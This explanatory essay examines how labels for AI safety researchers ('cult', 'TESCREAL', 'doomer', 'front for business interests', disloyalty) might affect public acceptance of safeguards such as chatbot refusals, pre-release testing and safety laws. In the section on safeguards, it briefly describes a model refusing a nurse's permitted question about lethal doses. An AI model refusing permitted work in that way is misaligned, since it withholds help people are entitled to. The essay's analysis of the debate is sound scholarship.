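# How ideological labels for AI safety researchers affect the legitimacy of AI safeguards

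## What do ideology, motive and legitimacy mean in this debate?

AI safety researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Some of them think the harm could extend to human extinction. Their critics have called them a cult, a religion, an ideology or a front for business interests. These labels describe the researchers, not the safeguards they propose, such as laws, tests and limits on what a chatbot will do. It is an open question whether suspicion of the researchers carries over to the safeguards.

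American opinion gives some reason to doubt that distrust of people who warn about AI weakens the case for safeguards. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released in September, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet 86 percent wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed AI down. Some of those leaders have warned of catastrophe, but distrust of them could easily strengthen the case for safeguards, since anyone who distrusts a company's boss has a reason to want an outsider checking the company. The trust question covered only company leaders, however, and distrust of researchers or campaigners, whom the standards would not bind, might have a different effect.

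### The people

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and advocates whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some work inside the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at nonprofits like Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which evaluate those companies' models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces much of the nonprofits' money to donors with ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The best known of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and building up the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.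 Another group is the rationalists, an online and Bay Area community around the forum LessWrong, where many arguments about AI risk first took shape and many safety researchers still post their findings. These groups overlap a good deal. METR, for instance, began as a project of another nonprofit, whose founder had come from OpenAI.

Many safety researchers have no such ties, or at least no visible ones. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 9,634 authors whose relevant papers were all about safety. All but 1,233 of them had written just one. This suggests that many may be computer scientists who are new to the field or worked in it only briefly, rather than members of a tight-knit movement, though paper counts don't measure beliefs. Some of the funding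 also comes from outside EA. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians entering the field, lists the British government's AI Security Institute among the grantmakers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, call it an oversimplification to assume that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism. (Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.) Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, pointed out that even at Anthropic, whose early staff and funders had deep EA ties, neither of the two siblings who run the company has identified as an effective altruist.

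AI ethics research is a separate field, concerned mostly with harms that AI systems already cause, such as when a biased program denies someone a job or a loan. If "AI safety" meant any work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, ethics research would be part of it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that definition appealing but at odds with how safety researchers and organisations use the term. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers and found concerns about opaque systems and weak governance in both fields, but ethics papers focused on injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers focused on what more capable systems might do. Few researchers work across both fields. Roytburg and Miller put 83 percent of collaborations within a single field, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95 percent of papers as disengaged from the other field.

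In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) trace the conflict between the fields partly to disagreement over how likely AI systems are to escape human control. They add that this disagreement feeds another, over whether people who voice that fear are acting in good faith. Someone who thinks the risk is near zero can easily attribute other people's constant warnings to ideology or money.

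### The safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that aims to prevent harm from AI. Five kinds come up in the dispute:

- A refusal, as when a chatbot declines to explain how to grow a dangerous virus.
- A use restriction, such as a clause in a company's terms that forbids customers to use its model for secret surveillance.
- A test before release, in which an evaluator like METR examines what a new model can do before the public gets it.
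- A company safety framework: a developer's published commitment to add protections once its models reach certain dangerous abilities.
- A legal standard, such as a statute obliging developers to meet independent safety requirements.

A refusal is a model declining a request, whereas a use restriction is a rule in a contract or policy. They are easy to confuse because both keep someone from getting what they wanted from a model. Training or a filter produces a refusal at the moment of the request, usually for a user who had no part in setting the rule. Under a use restriction, the model may still be able and ready to do what is forbidden, and the company enforces the rule by warning the customer or closing the account. A model may therefore refuse to tell a nurse about lethal doses even though the contract allows the question. It may also help with work that the contract forbids, because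 nothing in the request reveals the purpose.

The complaints also differ. A user who is refused resents being judged by a machine, or by the people who trained it. A government department restricted by a contract clause may ask why a supplier gets to set its policy, and it has the lawyers and the budget to bargain. Roytburg and Miller describe the design problem behind refusals as a choice between trying and declining when a system cannot reach a goal without some risk of harm. Engineering alone doesn't settle that choice. Someone has to make a judgement, so it could matter what users think of the person making it.

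### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is people's general belief that a measure or institution is proper and that they ought to accept it, even when it inconveniences them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, sharply distinguishes legitimacy from performance. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, because good behaviour does not establish its makers' right to set the rules. He cites the precedent of social media platforms, which gave far more people a chance to speak, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should decide who gets heard.

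Most research on legitimacy builds on *Managing Legitimacy*, an article by the sociologist Mark Suchman (1995). He distinguished pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on the audience's self-interest, from moral legitimacy, which rests on approval of the thing as right, and cognitive legitimacy, which exists when people find a thing comprehensible and take it for granted. His definition covered actions that people perceive as "desirable, proper, or appropriate". *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a later review that Suchman co-wrote, favours dropping "desirable" because it blurs legitimacy with reputation. The narrower definition suits safeguards, because people can accept a refusal without liking it.

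A hospital that is about to buy an AI model has an interest in having it tested before release, because the hospital will be held responsible for the model's mistakes. That interest gives the test pragmatic legitimacy, which depends fairly little on the testers' motives. The hospital's managers could think the testers were fanatics and still want the test.

Moral legitimacy is most in doubt for company safety frameworks. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique from the ethics side, objects that developers design these frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consulting the communities concerned. This objection would apply even if all the frameworks' thresholds were wise. Abiri makes a similar complaint about the "constitutions" and guardrails that companies write for their models. He argues that fair procedures and an appeals board can make such rules less arbitrary but cannot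 give them the public authorship they lack.

Cognitive legitimacy is harder to notice. *A Critical Examination of the Ethics of AI-Mediated Peer Review* (2023), which applies the idea to the use of AI in judging scientific papers, describes it as a judgement people make passively, without evaluating. A chatbot's refusal to help make nerve gas probably has this kind of legitimacy, which is strong because hardly anyone has thought about the refusal. Deephouse and colleagues describe a model in which people go on accepting an institution passively until some shock makes them reassess it. Such a shock might be a refusal to answer an obviously harmless question, or a news story about the beliefs of the people who wrote the rule.

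The same review distinguishes performance challenges, which dispute whether an organisation does its job, from value challenges, which dispute whether the job or the organisation's purpose is acceptable at all. Saying that a filter blocks too many innocent questions is a performance challenge, while calling it the work of a cult is a value challenge. According to the review, value challenges threaten moral legitimacy in particular. If that is right, an ideological label should first weaken acceptance among people who accept a safeguard because they think it is right, and have much less effect on those who accept it because it is useful to them. This prediction comes from theory and could turn out to be false.

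### Ideology and motive

In its neutral sense, an ideology is a set of values and assumptions that a group shares and uses to make sense of the world. The AI safety community has one, as do economists and environmentalists. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* calls the community an "epistemic community", meaning one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and finds it active in web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Having an ideology in this sense doesn't imply that the community's members are wrong or that evidence couldn't change their minds.

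In its pejorative sense, an ideological label implies that a group is driven by creed, faith or politics and not by evidence. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the US Defense Department, used the word this way when he told Fox News that effective altruism and AI safety advocacy grew out of a "deep-rooted ideology", which he found rather dystopian, Scribner reported. Academic critics use the word too, most prominently those who coined TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements from transhumanism to longtermism. Critics often use evidence that a group is ideological in the neutral sense to support the pejorative one. Shared funders, forums and vocabulary show that a group has an outlook, which is all the neutral sense requires. To justify the pejorative sense, a critic must also show that the group's members would say the same thing whatever the evidence was.

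Labels also differ in the motive they suggest. Motive attribution is an observer's inference about why someone makes a claim. "Cult" suggests that researchers are sincere but reason badly, while "front for business interests" suggests that they are lying, though they may reason well. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, reports a version of each inference. Participants at AI companies spoke of "deep believers" who leave universities to join them, while more sceptical participants pointed out that companies answerable to investors have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. Both could be true of the same company. Evidence of sincerity would help against the charge of lying, but not against the charge of fanaticism.

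### The four-step chain

If labels do weaken safeguards, the simplest route has four steps. People hear the label, infer a bad motive, distrust the claim about risk, and then reject the safeguard. People can drop out at each step, so fewer may reject the safeguard than hear the label. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half the public hears the label and that half of those who reach each step go on to the next. About six people in a hundred would then reject the safeguard because of the label.

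Commentators are most likely to overrate the step of hearing the label, because they have heard it many times themselves. Most voters may never hear about a quarrel over effective altruism, or may hear the phrase without knowing what it means. Researchers can check this by asking people in surveys whether they recognise the term and what they think it means, ideally before and after a campaign against it.

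People who hear a label such as "cult" may not infer the motive it implies. If the label comes from an official eager for faster AI development, they may conclude more about the official than about the safety researchers. Testing this requires an experiment that shows the label to a random half of the participants and then asks everyone why they think the warning was issued. An ordinary survey could not establish whether the label changed people's views, because people who already distrust safety researchers are the most likely to pick it up.

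A speaker's bad motive does not oblige anyone to disbelieve the claim. A locksmith profits from telling a customer that a lock is weak, but the customer can still inspect the lock. Most people cannot check claims about AI risk for themselves, so motive may matter more here than usual. The right experiment to test this would keep the claim and the evidence fixed, vary only the speaker's apparent motive, and measure belief in the claim separately from liking for the speaker.

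The last step is support for the safeguard itself, which may come from people who never believed the warning. A parent who finds talk of extinction absurd can still want chatbots tested because of what they might tell a child. A study can isolate this step by attributing the same safeguard to different sponsors and measuring support for each version. How legislators vote and whether users leave for a model that refuses less are better evidence than what people tell pollsters.

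A label could also bypass the chain. Deephouse and colleagues discuss "legitimacy spillover", in which people judge an unfamiliar governance scheme by their feelings about the organisations attached to it. Someone could therefore dislike a safety standard without forming any view about the risk. An official could also repeat the label to justify a decision made for other reasons. The chain might break for nearly every voter and still hold for the one official who writes the purchasing rules, so a result from a public survey can't simply be applied to governments or chatbot users.

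## Who calls AI safety researchers ideological or religious, and what do they mean?

Critics of the AI safety community make five main charges: that it is a religion or cult, that it spreads a harmful ideology, that it serves business interests, that it distracts from harms AI already causes, and that it is disloyal to the United States. The critics range from venture capitalists and Pentagon officials to socialists and AI ethics researchers. A researcher could be guilty of one charge but not the others. The charges also target different safeguards. Those of harmful ideology and distraction come mostly from people who want more protection from AI companies.

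### A religion or a cult

The best-known version of this accusation comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, wrote that "AI risk" had "developed into a cult". He asked what testable hypothesis lies behind the claim that AI could kill everyone, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. He thought the believers had mostly failed to answer, and he called their position non-scientific. He then matched Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society after which everything will be different, to AI phrase by phrase. In his comparison, the arrival of AI is the transformation, only dramatic events such as bans and airstrikes on data centres can change the outcome, and the believers' reward is that everyone admits they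 were right.

Only the complaint about method bears on whether the warnings are true. A forecast that nobody can test is weak whoever makes it, and a researcher can respond by proposing a test. The resemblance to millenarian movements is at most a reason for suspicion. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, objected in margin notes on Andreessen's essay that shouting "cult" does not answer the question. *Why AI may not save the world*, a reply on LessWrong, disputed the essay's claim that AI is only code and cannot have goals of its own. It argued that nobody can rule out such goals because nobody knows what happens inside large language models. That may be so, but it does not provide the test Andreessen demanded.

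Andreessen was arguing against new AI laws in general, but he named the most drastic proposals, a ban on AI development and military strikes on data centres. The idea of strikes came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist who founded LessWrong and argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen treated Yudkowsky as a typical critic of AI, when he is among the most extreme.

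The same essay attacked limits on what a chatbot may say, but on other grounds. Andreessen argued that once any framework for restricting content exists, governments and activists will demand more and more restriction, and a small American coastal elite will impose its morality on everyone else. This objection is about legitimacy and does not depend on whether anyone in AI safety is religious in any sense. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* reported that a manifesto he published a few months later listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and the "Precautionary Principle" among the names of the enemy.

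Peter Thiel, another technology investor, made the charge in openly Christian terms in private lectures in San Francisco in 2025. According to press accounts, he argued that the Antichrist would gain power by promising to protect people from catastrophes such as runaway AI, and he named Yudkowsky as the sort of person he had in mind. He was objecting to international regulation, because he thinks a body strong enough to halt a dangerous technology everywhere would amount to a world government. Andreessen uses similar religious language but thinks the believers fear an apocalypse that isn't coming, whereas Thiel takes the apocalypse seriously and expects it to come from the people who offer protection.

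By 2026 critics were applying such labels to the rules for a particular chatbot. *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (Orlowski, 2026) attacked the "constitution" in which Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave. The British magazine Spiked, which published the piece, said in its summary that the constitution reflects a "misanthropic, ultra-utilitarian" effective altruist agenda. This criticism bears directly on a safeguard, because the constitution helps determine what Claude refuses.

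### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to kill everyone inside. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* reports that he faces 13 felony charges, including attempted murder, and that his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. He had written online about his fear that AI would cause human extinction, and in a podcast interview that January he called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence.

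The same day, Andreessen wrote on X that people who proselytise for an "apocalypse cult" bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence, and he attached a photograph of Charles Manson. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called the attack "the predictable endpoint of an ideology" with billions of dollars behind it.

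The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that collected the reactions, summarised a more careful argument by the essayist Jordan Shatal. Shatal asked what moral framework permits someone to do no more than write op-eds if the threat really is existential. On utilitarian reasoning, a larger harm justifies a more extreme response. Yudkowsky held that "only law can prevent extinction". He presumably reasons that several companies could build superintelligence, so an attack on one executive would leave the danger in place and discredit everyone who had warned of it. That answers Shatal in utilitarian terms, though it might not dissuade someone who had given up on the law.

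AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, and Yudkowsky put some of the blame on accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and with fewer restrictions. In *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Platformer noted Altman's plea to lower the temperature of the debate and asked who had raised it in the first place. It also reported that a few days earlier someone had fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre. The note at the scene read "no data centers", which suggests that fear of extinction isn't the only motive for violence over AI.

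Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* nonetheless connected the accused man's beliefs to what he allegedly did. It also mentioned the Zizians, a cult-like group with links to six deaths. Researchers could follow its advice to tone down the rhetoric without changing their estimates of the risk. Andreessen's remark left them no such option, because he held the people who warn of the risk responsible for what their listeners do.

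### A harmful ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. Torres belonged to the longtermist movement for years and now identifies as an "ardent apostate". In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation between the two, Torres recalls that the acronym began as shorthand because their draft kept listing every movement each influential person belonged to, and the lists became unmanageable.

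The letters in TESCREAL stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human bodies and minds. Extropianism was their first organised movement, in the early 1990s. Singularitarians expect an AI that can improve itself to quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. Modern cosmists hope to colonise space and re-engineer the universe. According to Torres, rationalism grew from the idea that building such a future would take very clear thinking.

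Gebru and Torres's paper links these movements to eugenics and then to today's AI companies. Drawing on Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, and on the authors' own account, the argument runs as follows:

1. The first eugenicists, from Francis Galton onwards, tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They wanted people with prized traits to have more and people they judged unfit to have fewer.
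2. Members of that movement developed transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley, an outspoken eugenicist, popularised the word in 1957. If breeding could perfect humanity, the thinking went, technology might let people surpass it.
3. Genetic engineering then opened the way to a second wave of eugenics, which would alter people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place the TESCREAL movements in this wave.
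4. The movements still share members, rich backers and discriminatory attitudes. As evidence the paper cites a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, whose work it considers scientific racism. The movements also share a vision of the future that contains both a paradise and an apocalypse.
5. This outlook drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task, even though many who work on AGI don't hold it.
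6. A system that can supposedly do anything has no defined use, so nobody can design proper tests of what it should and should not do. It is therefore unsafe.

The sixth step doesn't depend on the other five. An engineer who had never heard of Galton could object that a general-purpose model has too many uses to test, and someone who accepted the whole history could still think the testing problem can be solved. The ancestry is meant to explain why people want AGI so badly, and why the resulting systems harm marginalised groups most. Torres says transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a version of eugenics, and that its defenders call it "liberal eugenics" to distinguish it from the coercive kind. The strength of the argument from ancestry depends a good deal on whether that distinction holds up, and Torres doubts that it would in practice.

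*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, challenges AGI companies' claim to be protecting people. It accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. By calling itself a safety organisation, a company can present its own race to build AGI as protection from AGI. Gebru and Torres want developers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. That would be a far stricter limit than the safety tests most companies accept, so anyone who cites TESCREAL as a reason to deregulate AI is reversing their argument.

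The replies have focused on how the label groups different movements together. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the idea is "highly polemical" and ignores strands in AI's history that don't fit. Torres answered that what counts as polemical depends on who is judging, and that there is good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and so often racist. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, questions whether the label is informative at all and objects to sharing a category with Andreessen. Andreessen expects AI to transform life roughly as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal.

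Brennan also rejects Torres's description of transhumanists like Yudkowsky as pro-extinction, calling Yudkowsky "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". They disagree partly about whether an uploaded mind with Brennan's memories and personality would be Brennan. Torres thinks it wouldn't be, and so considers humanity extinct in a future full of such minds, while Brennan thinks people could have survived in that future.

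*Whose Safety?*, the critique of company safety frameworks, builds on the TESCREAL paper with a count of published research. It used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central. *Whose Safety?* attributes this omission to the field's intellectual roots in eugenics.

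Some of the gap comes from how the papers were sorted. Each paper could have only one label, and the definition of ethics research included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would almost automatically count as ethics. The eight passing mentions are harder to explain by sorting. Still, a field that studies bioweapons and loss of control might neglect race for reasons unrelated to Galton, and counting papers isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

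The practical complaint is that most company frameworks contain thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for a model that systematically disadvantages Black users in housing or employment. *Whose Safety?* names two exceptions. Nvidia's framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee for review, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Other companies could copy these clauses regardless of what anyone concludes about the history.

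### The religious charge against accelerationists

Torres applies the religious description to accelerationists as well as to people who fear AI. Torres told Religion News Service that TESCREAL is a "secular religion" large enough to contain a "clash of eschatologies", meaning rival doctrines about how the world ends. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres said that doomers and accelerationists imagine much the same future, in which people become digital, live forever and colonise space, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody first. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compares the dispute to skirmishes between denominations, each so sure of its view of AI that it could justify almost anything.

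The accelerationists have supplied some of the evidence. On an early website, the "effective accelerationism" movement, which began partly as a parody of effective altruism, declared "no affinity for biological humans" and promised to "preserve the light of technocapital". In his essay, Andreessen predicts that every child will have an AI tutor offering "the machine version of infinite love", and calls the spread of AI a moral obligation. Jacobs thought it odd that, in the same essay, Andreessen dismissed AI as code no more alive than a toaster whenever he discussed danger.

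Even Brennan, who dislikes the bundle, concedes that the two camps resemble each other: "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran." But if both camps are religious, calling one of them religious doesn't help a legislator choose between them when deciding whether to regulate.

### A front for business interests

Andreessen borrowed an idea from economists to explain who gains from AI regulation. During Prohibition, Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they thought it immoral, while bootleggers grew rich selling it illegally. In his version, the Baptists sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out start-ups and open-source competitors. He also counts salaried safety researchers as bootleggers because, he says, they are "paid to be doomers".

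His more interesting claim is that the bootleggers end up writing the law even when the Baptists are sincere and right. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a banking reform meant to end the problem of banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks grew much larger after it passed. The law may not have caused that growth, but the general worry is reasonable because large firms can afford lawyers and compliance staff that small ones can't.

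David Sacks made the charge while he was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, says Sacks believes companies like Anthropic talk about safety only so that the coming rules will handicap their competitors. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Sacks also blamed what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' poor opinion of AI.

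Some facts support the accusation. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic. But the accusers have interests too. Super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, have repeated the claim that "doomers" promote regulation to favour Anthropic. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back some of them, and Sacks has since launched his own super PAC.

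A reader who distrusts both sides can look at the terms of a proposed law. A law that makes every developer pay for an expensive audit gives large companies an advantage, but one that binds only the largest developers does not. The charge therefore fits some legal standards much better than others. It hardly fits refusals, because a chatbot that declines too many requests loses users to competitors.

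Anthropic replies that good governance of AI requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised that company's safety practices, denied that safety advocates raise the alarm in order to help AI labs. But he conceded that many of them risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would really hurt those companies. If he is right, business influence would make safeguards too weak, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks fears.

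### A distraction from present harms

Critics from AI ethics argue that discussing extinction takes up limited time that lawmakers, journalists and funders could spend on problems such as biased hiring programs or police surveillance. Gebru and Torres make this argument in their paper, as does the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman in an article that DAIR quotes. Zuckerman writes that if principles of justice and representation governed the conversation, "we would be paying more attention to whom AI systems include and ..."

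*Whose Safety?* supports the charge by quoting two prominent people who warn about AI. In 2023 an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told *Rolling Stone* the same year that he thought digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

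These remarks show how the two men rank the dangers, but they don't provide the evidence the charge needs, that work on one danger takes anything away from the other. The public, at least, doesn't seem very distracted by existential risk. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

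Policymakers may be different. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which campaigns for fairness and accountability in AI, told the same newspaper that funding for the opposing camps has polarised the field. She said officials now see AI safety as something to either embrace or resist, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. By her account, the dispute itself causes much of the distraction, so the accelerationists' donors share the blame.

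Unlike the other charges, this one doesn't depend on a bad motive, because a warning could be sincere, well argued and even correct, and still draw attention away from other problems. Critics aim it at company frameworks and government testing programmes that deal only with catastrophe, and the obvious remedy is to widen them.

### Disloyalty

In September 2026 the US Defense Department posted a picture of President Trump with a raised fist and the caption "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had mocked "defective altruism" earlier that year. Futrelle describes that remark as a jab at Anthropic, which had balked at the Pentagon's demand for a contract without safeguards restricting how it used the company's AI. Trump made the broader accusation that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said only China was happy about it.

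Officials offered only slogans, but conservative writers have tried to supply an argument. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* begins with a parent who values a daughter's smile more than a stranger's. It argues that effective altruists regard this preference as an evolutionary defect because they believe every sentient being, in every place and time, has the same moral claim on everyone. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* adds that the movement converts every good into units such as lives saved per dollar, which look neutral but conceal ideological assumptions. A critic could conclude that someone who thought this way would have no special loyalty to the United States and should not be setting terms for its armed forces.

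The conclusion doesn't follow as easily as it seems to. Someone who cared equally about everyone might decide that the world is safer with America ahead in AI, and a thoroughly patriotic American might want limits on the Pentagon's use of AI to protect other Americans' rights.

Peter Singer, the philosopher who helped launch effective altruism, replies to the Pentagon's slogan in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He rejects the phrase "putting shrimp over families", which he attributes to an internal White House memo. He writes that donors have given $1.4 billion through the charity evaluator GiveWell to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. This is a strong defence of the movement's charitable record, but it has little bearing on whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its product.

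### The same facts from left and right

Critics on the left and right often start from the same facts: effective altruism's ties to Anthropic, its funding from technology fortunes, and the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who was once its most famous donor. In The Nation, Futrelle dismisses the Trump administration's story as a conspiracy theory but considers effective altruism's excesses far worse than the doomerism Trump complains about. Gyauch-Lewis argues in The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) claims that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. It notes that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, hired Caroline Ellison,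 who was convicted for her part in Bankman-Fried's fraud.

On the right, Atwell's *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (2026) objects to the movement's harm to people and to "AI-driven morality". Townhall, the conservative site that published the column, tagged it with Bankman-Fried, Anthropic, fraud and human dignity. The first three tags would fit the left's articles equally well. Futrelle reports that Breitbart describes the donors as "far-left" billionaires in a globalist plot to control AI. The New Republic describes the same class of donors as an oligarchy.

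The two sides also object to the same moral calculations for different reasons. Gebru complains that effective altruists reason in the abstract instead of connecting with the people around them, and she and Torres think this harms marginalised groups. The objection in Pirate Wires concerns the family. Both sides also use the word "cult". Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult", and Andreessen described concern about AI risk in similar terms three years earlier.

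Their recommendations have almost nothing in common. Andreessen wants AI companies to build as fast as they can. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, describes plans for an institute that would press newly elected progressives in Congress to confront an "out-of-control AI race". Someone who learned from Torres that AI safety is a cult might well want stricter rules for AI companies, while someone who learned it from Andreessen might want none. A survey showing that effective altruism is unpopular would therefore be little evidence about support for safeguards unless respondents also said what they disliked about the movement.

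### The word "doomer"

The meaning of "doomer" varies by speaker. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres uses it fairly precisely, for people who share the techno-utopian vision but think AGI is likely to kill everybody. Andreessen extends it to people who worry about hate speech, misinformation or lost jobs. The super PACs apply it to the whole AI safety community. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), an Associated Press report that Fortune published, had a headline that called the accused "a 20-year-old AI doomer".

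Many of the people described consider the word an insult. Critics who use it sometimes answer that the movement has never agreed on a name for itself, and that "AI safety" also covers researchers with quite different concerns. This answer has some merit, since some of those who fear extinction proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which Andreessen noted in 2023 had not caught on. A description such as "people who think AI may cause human extinction" would be accurate and polite, but too long for a headline.

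More importantly, the word hides disagreement about safeguards. Brennan has friends who work at Anthropic and others who see the company as part of the problem. Brennan told Religion News Service about parties where half the guests think the other half is "driving humanity extinct". Some of the people critics call doomers want work on superintelligence to stop immediately, while others build advanced models and want them tested.

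Support for safeguards also extends well beyond the people the label fairly describes. The Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders had all endorsed a declaration that calls for human control of AI and accountability for AI companies. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed it. These allies don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's worst fears.

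## Is the description accurate, and does it matter to whether the warnings are true?

The labels are partly accurate as descriptions of people. A fairly small network of AI safety researchers shares funders, workplaces and a midwinter ceremony. But much of the concern about AI comes from outside that network, and even an accurate description of the people who give a warning cannot establish whether the warning is true.

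### Shared funders, a ceremony and a narrow membership

Duncan (2026) writes in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a critical essay on the rationalists, that alumni of the movement work at the AI companies, the safety institutes and the philanthropic organisations that decide what "AI safety" means. Engaged Dharma's *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025) quotes the anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman, who has studied rationalists and effective altruists, as saying that they built a "vast, well-funded ecosystem" to spread and validate their ideology. This overlap makes agreement among them less convincing. If one donor supports ten researchers, the forum where they post and the people who review their work, the ten reaching the same conclusion is weaker evidence than ten strangers doing so.

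Secular Solstice, a rationalist holiday, comes closest to outright religion. In December 2025, nearly 500 people filled a Berkeley music hall for the Bay Area's version. Duncan describes a live band, a choir of 28 and chandeliers that dimmed one by one as the songs moved from humanity's distant past to its future. Royster reports in *At Bay Area’s Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* that Raymond Arnold, who created the holiday in 2011, sat on the edge of the stage and told the crowd, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He thought it might be the last Solstice. Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, has described his role in the community as "village priest".

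His aims were less priestly, since a preacher would normally want converts. In *Follow-through on Bay Solstice*, the organiser wrote that he wanted to face the possibility that AI would soon kill everyone, without urging others to believe it. He also circulated a feedback form and particularly wanted answers from anyone who had felt alienated.

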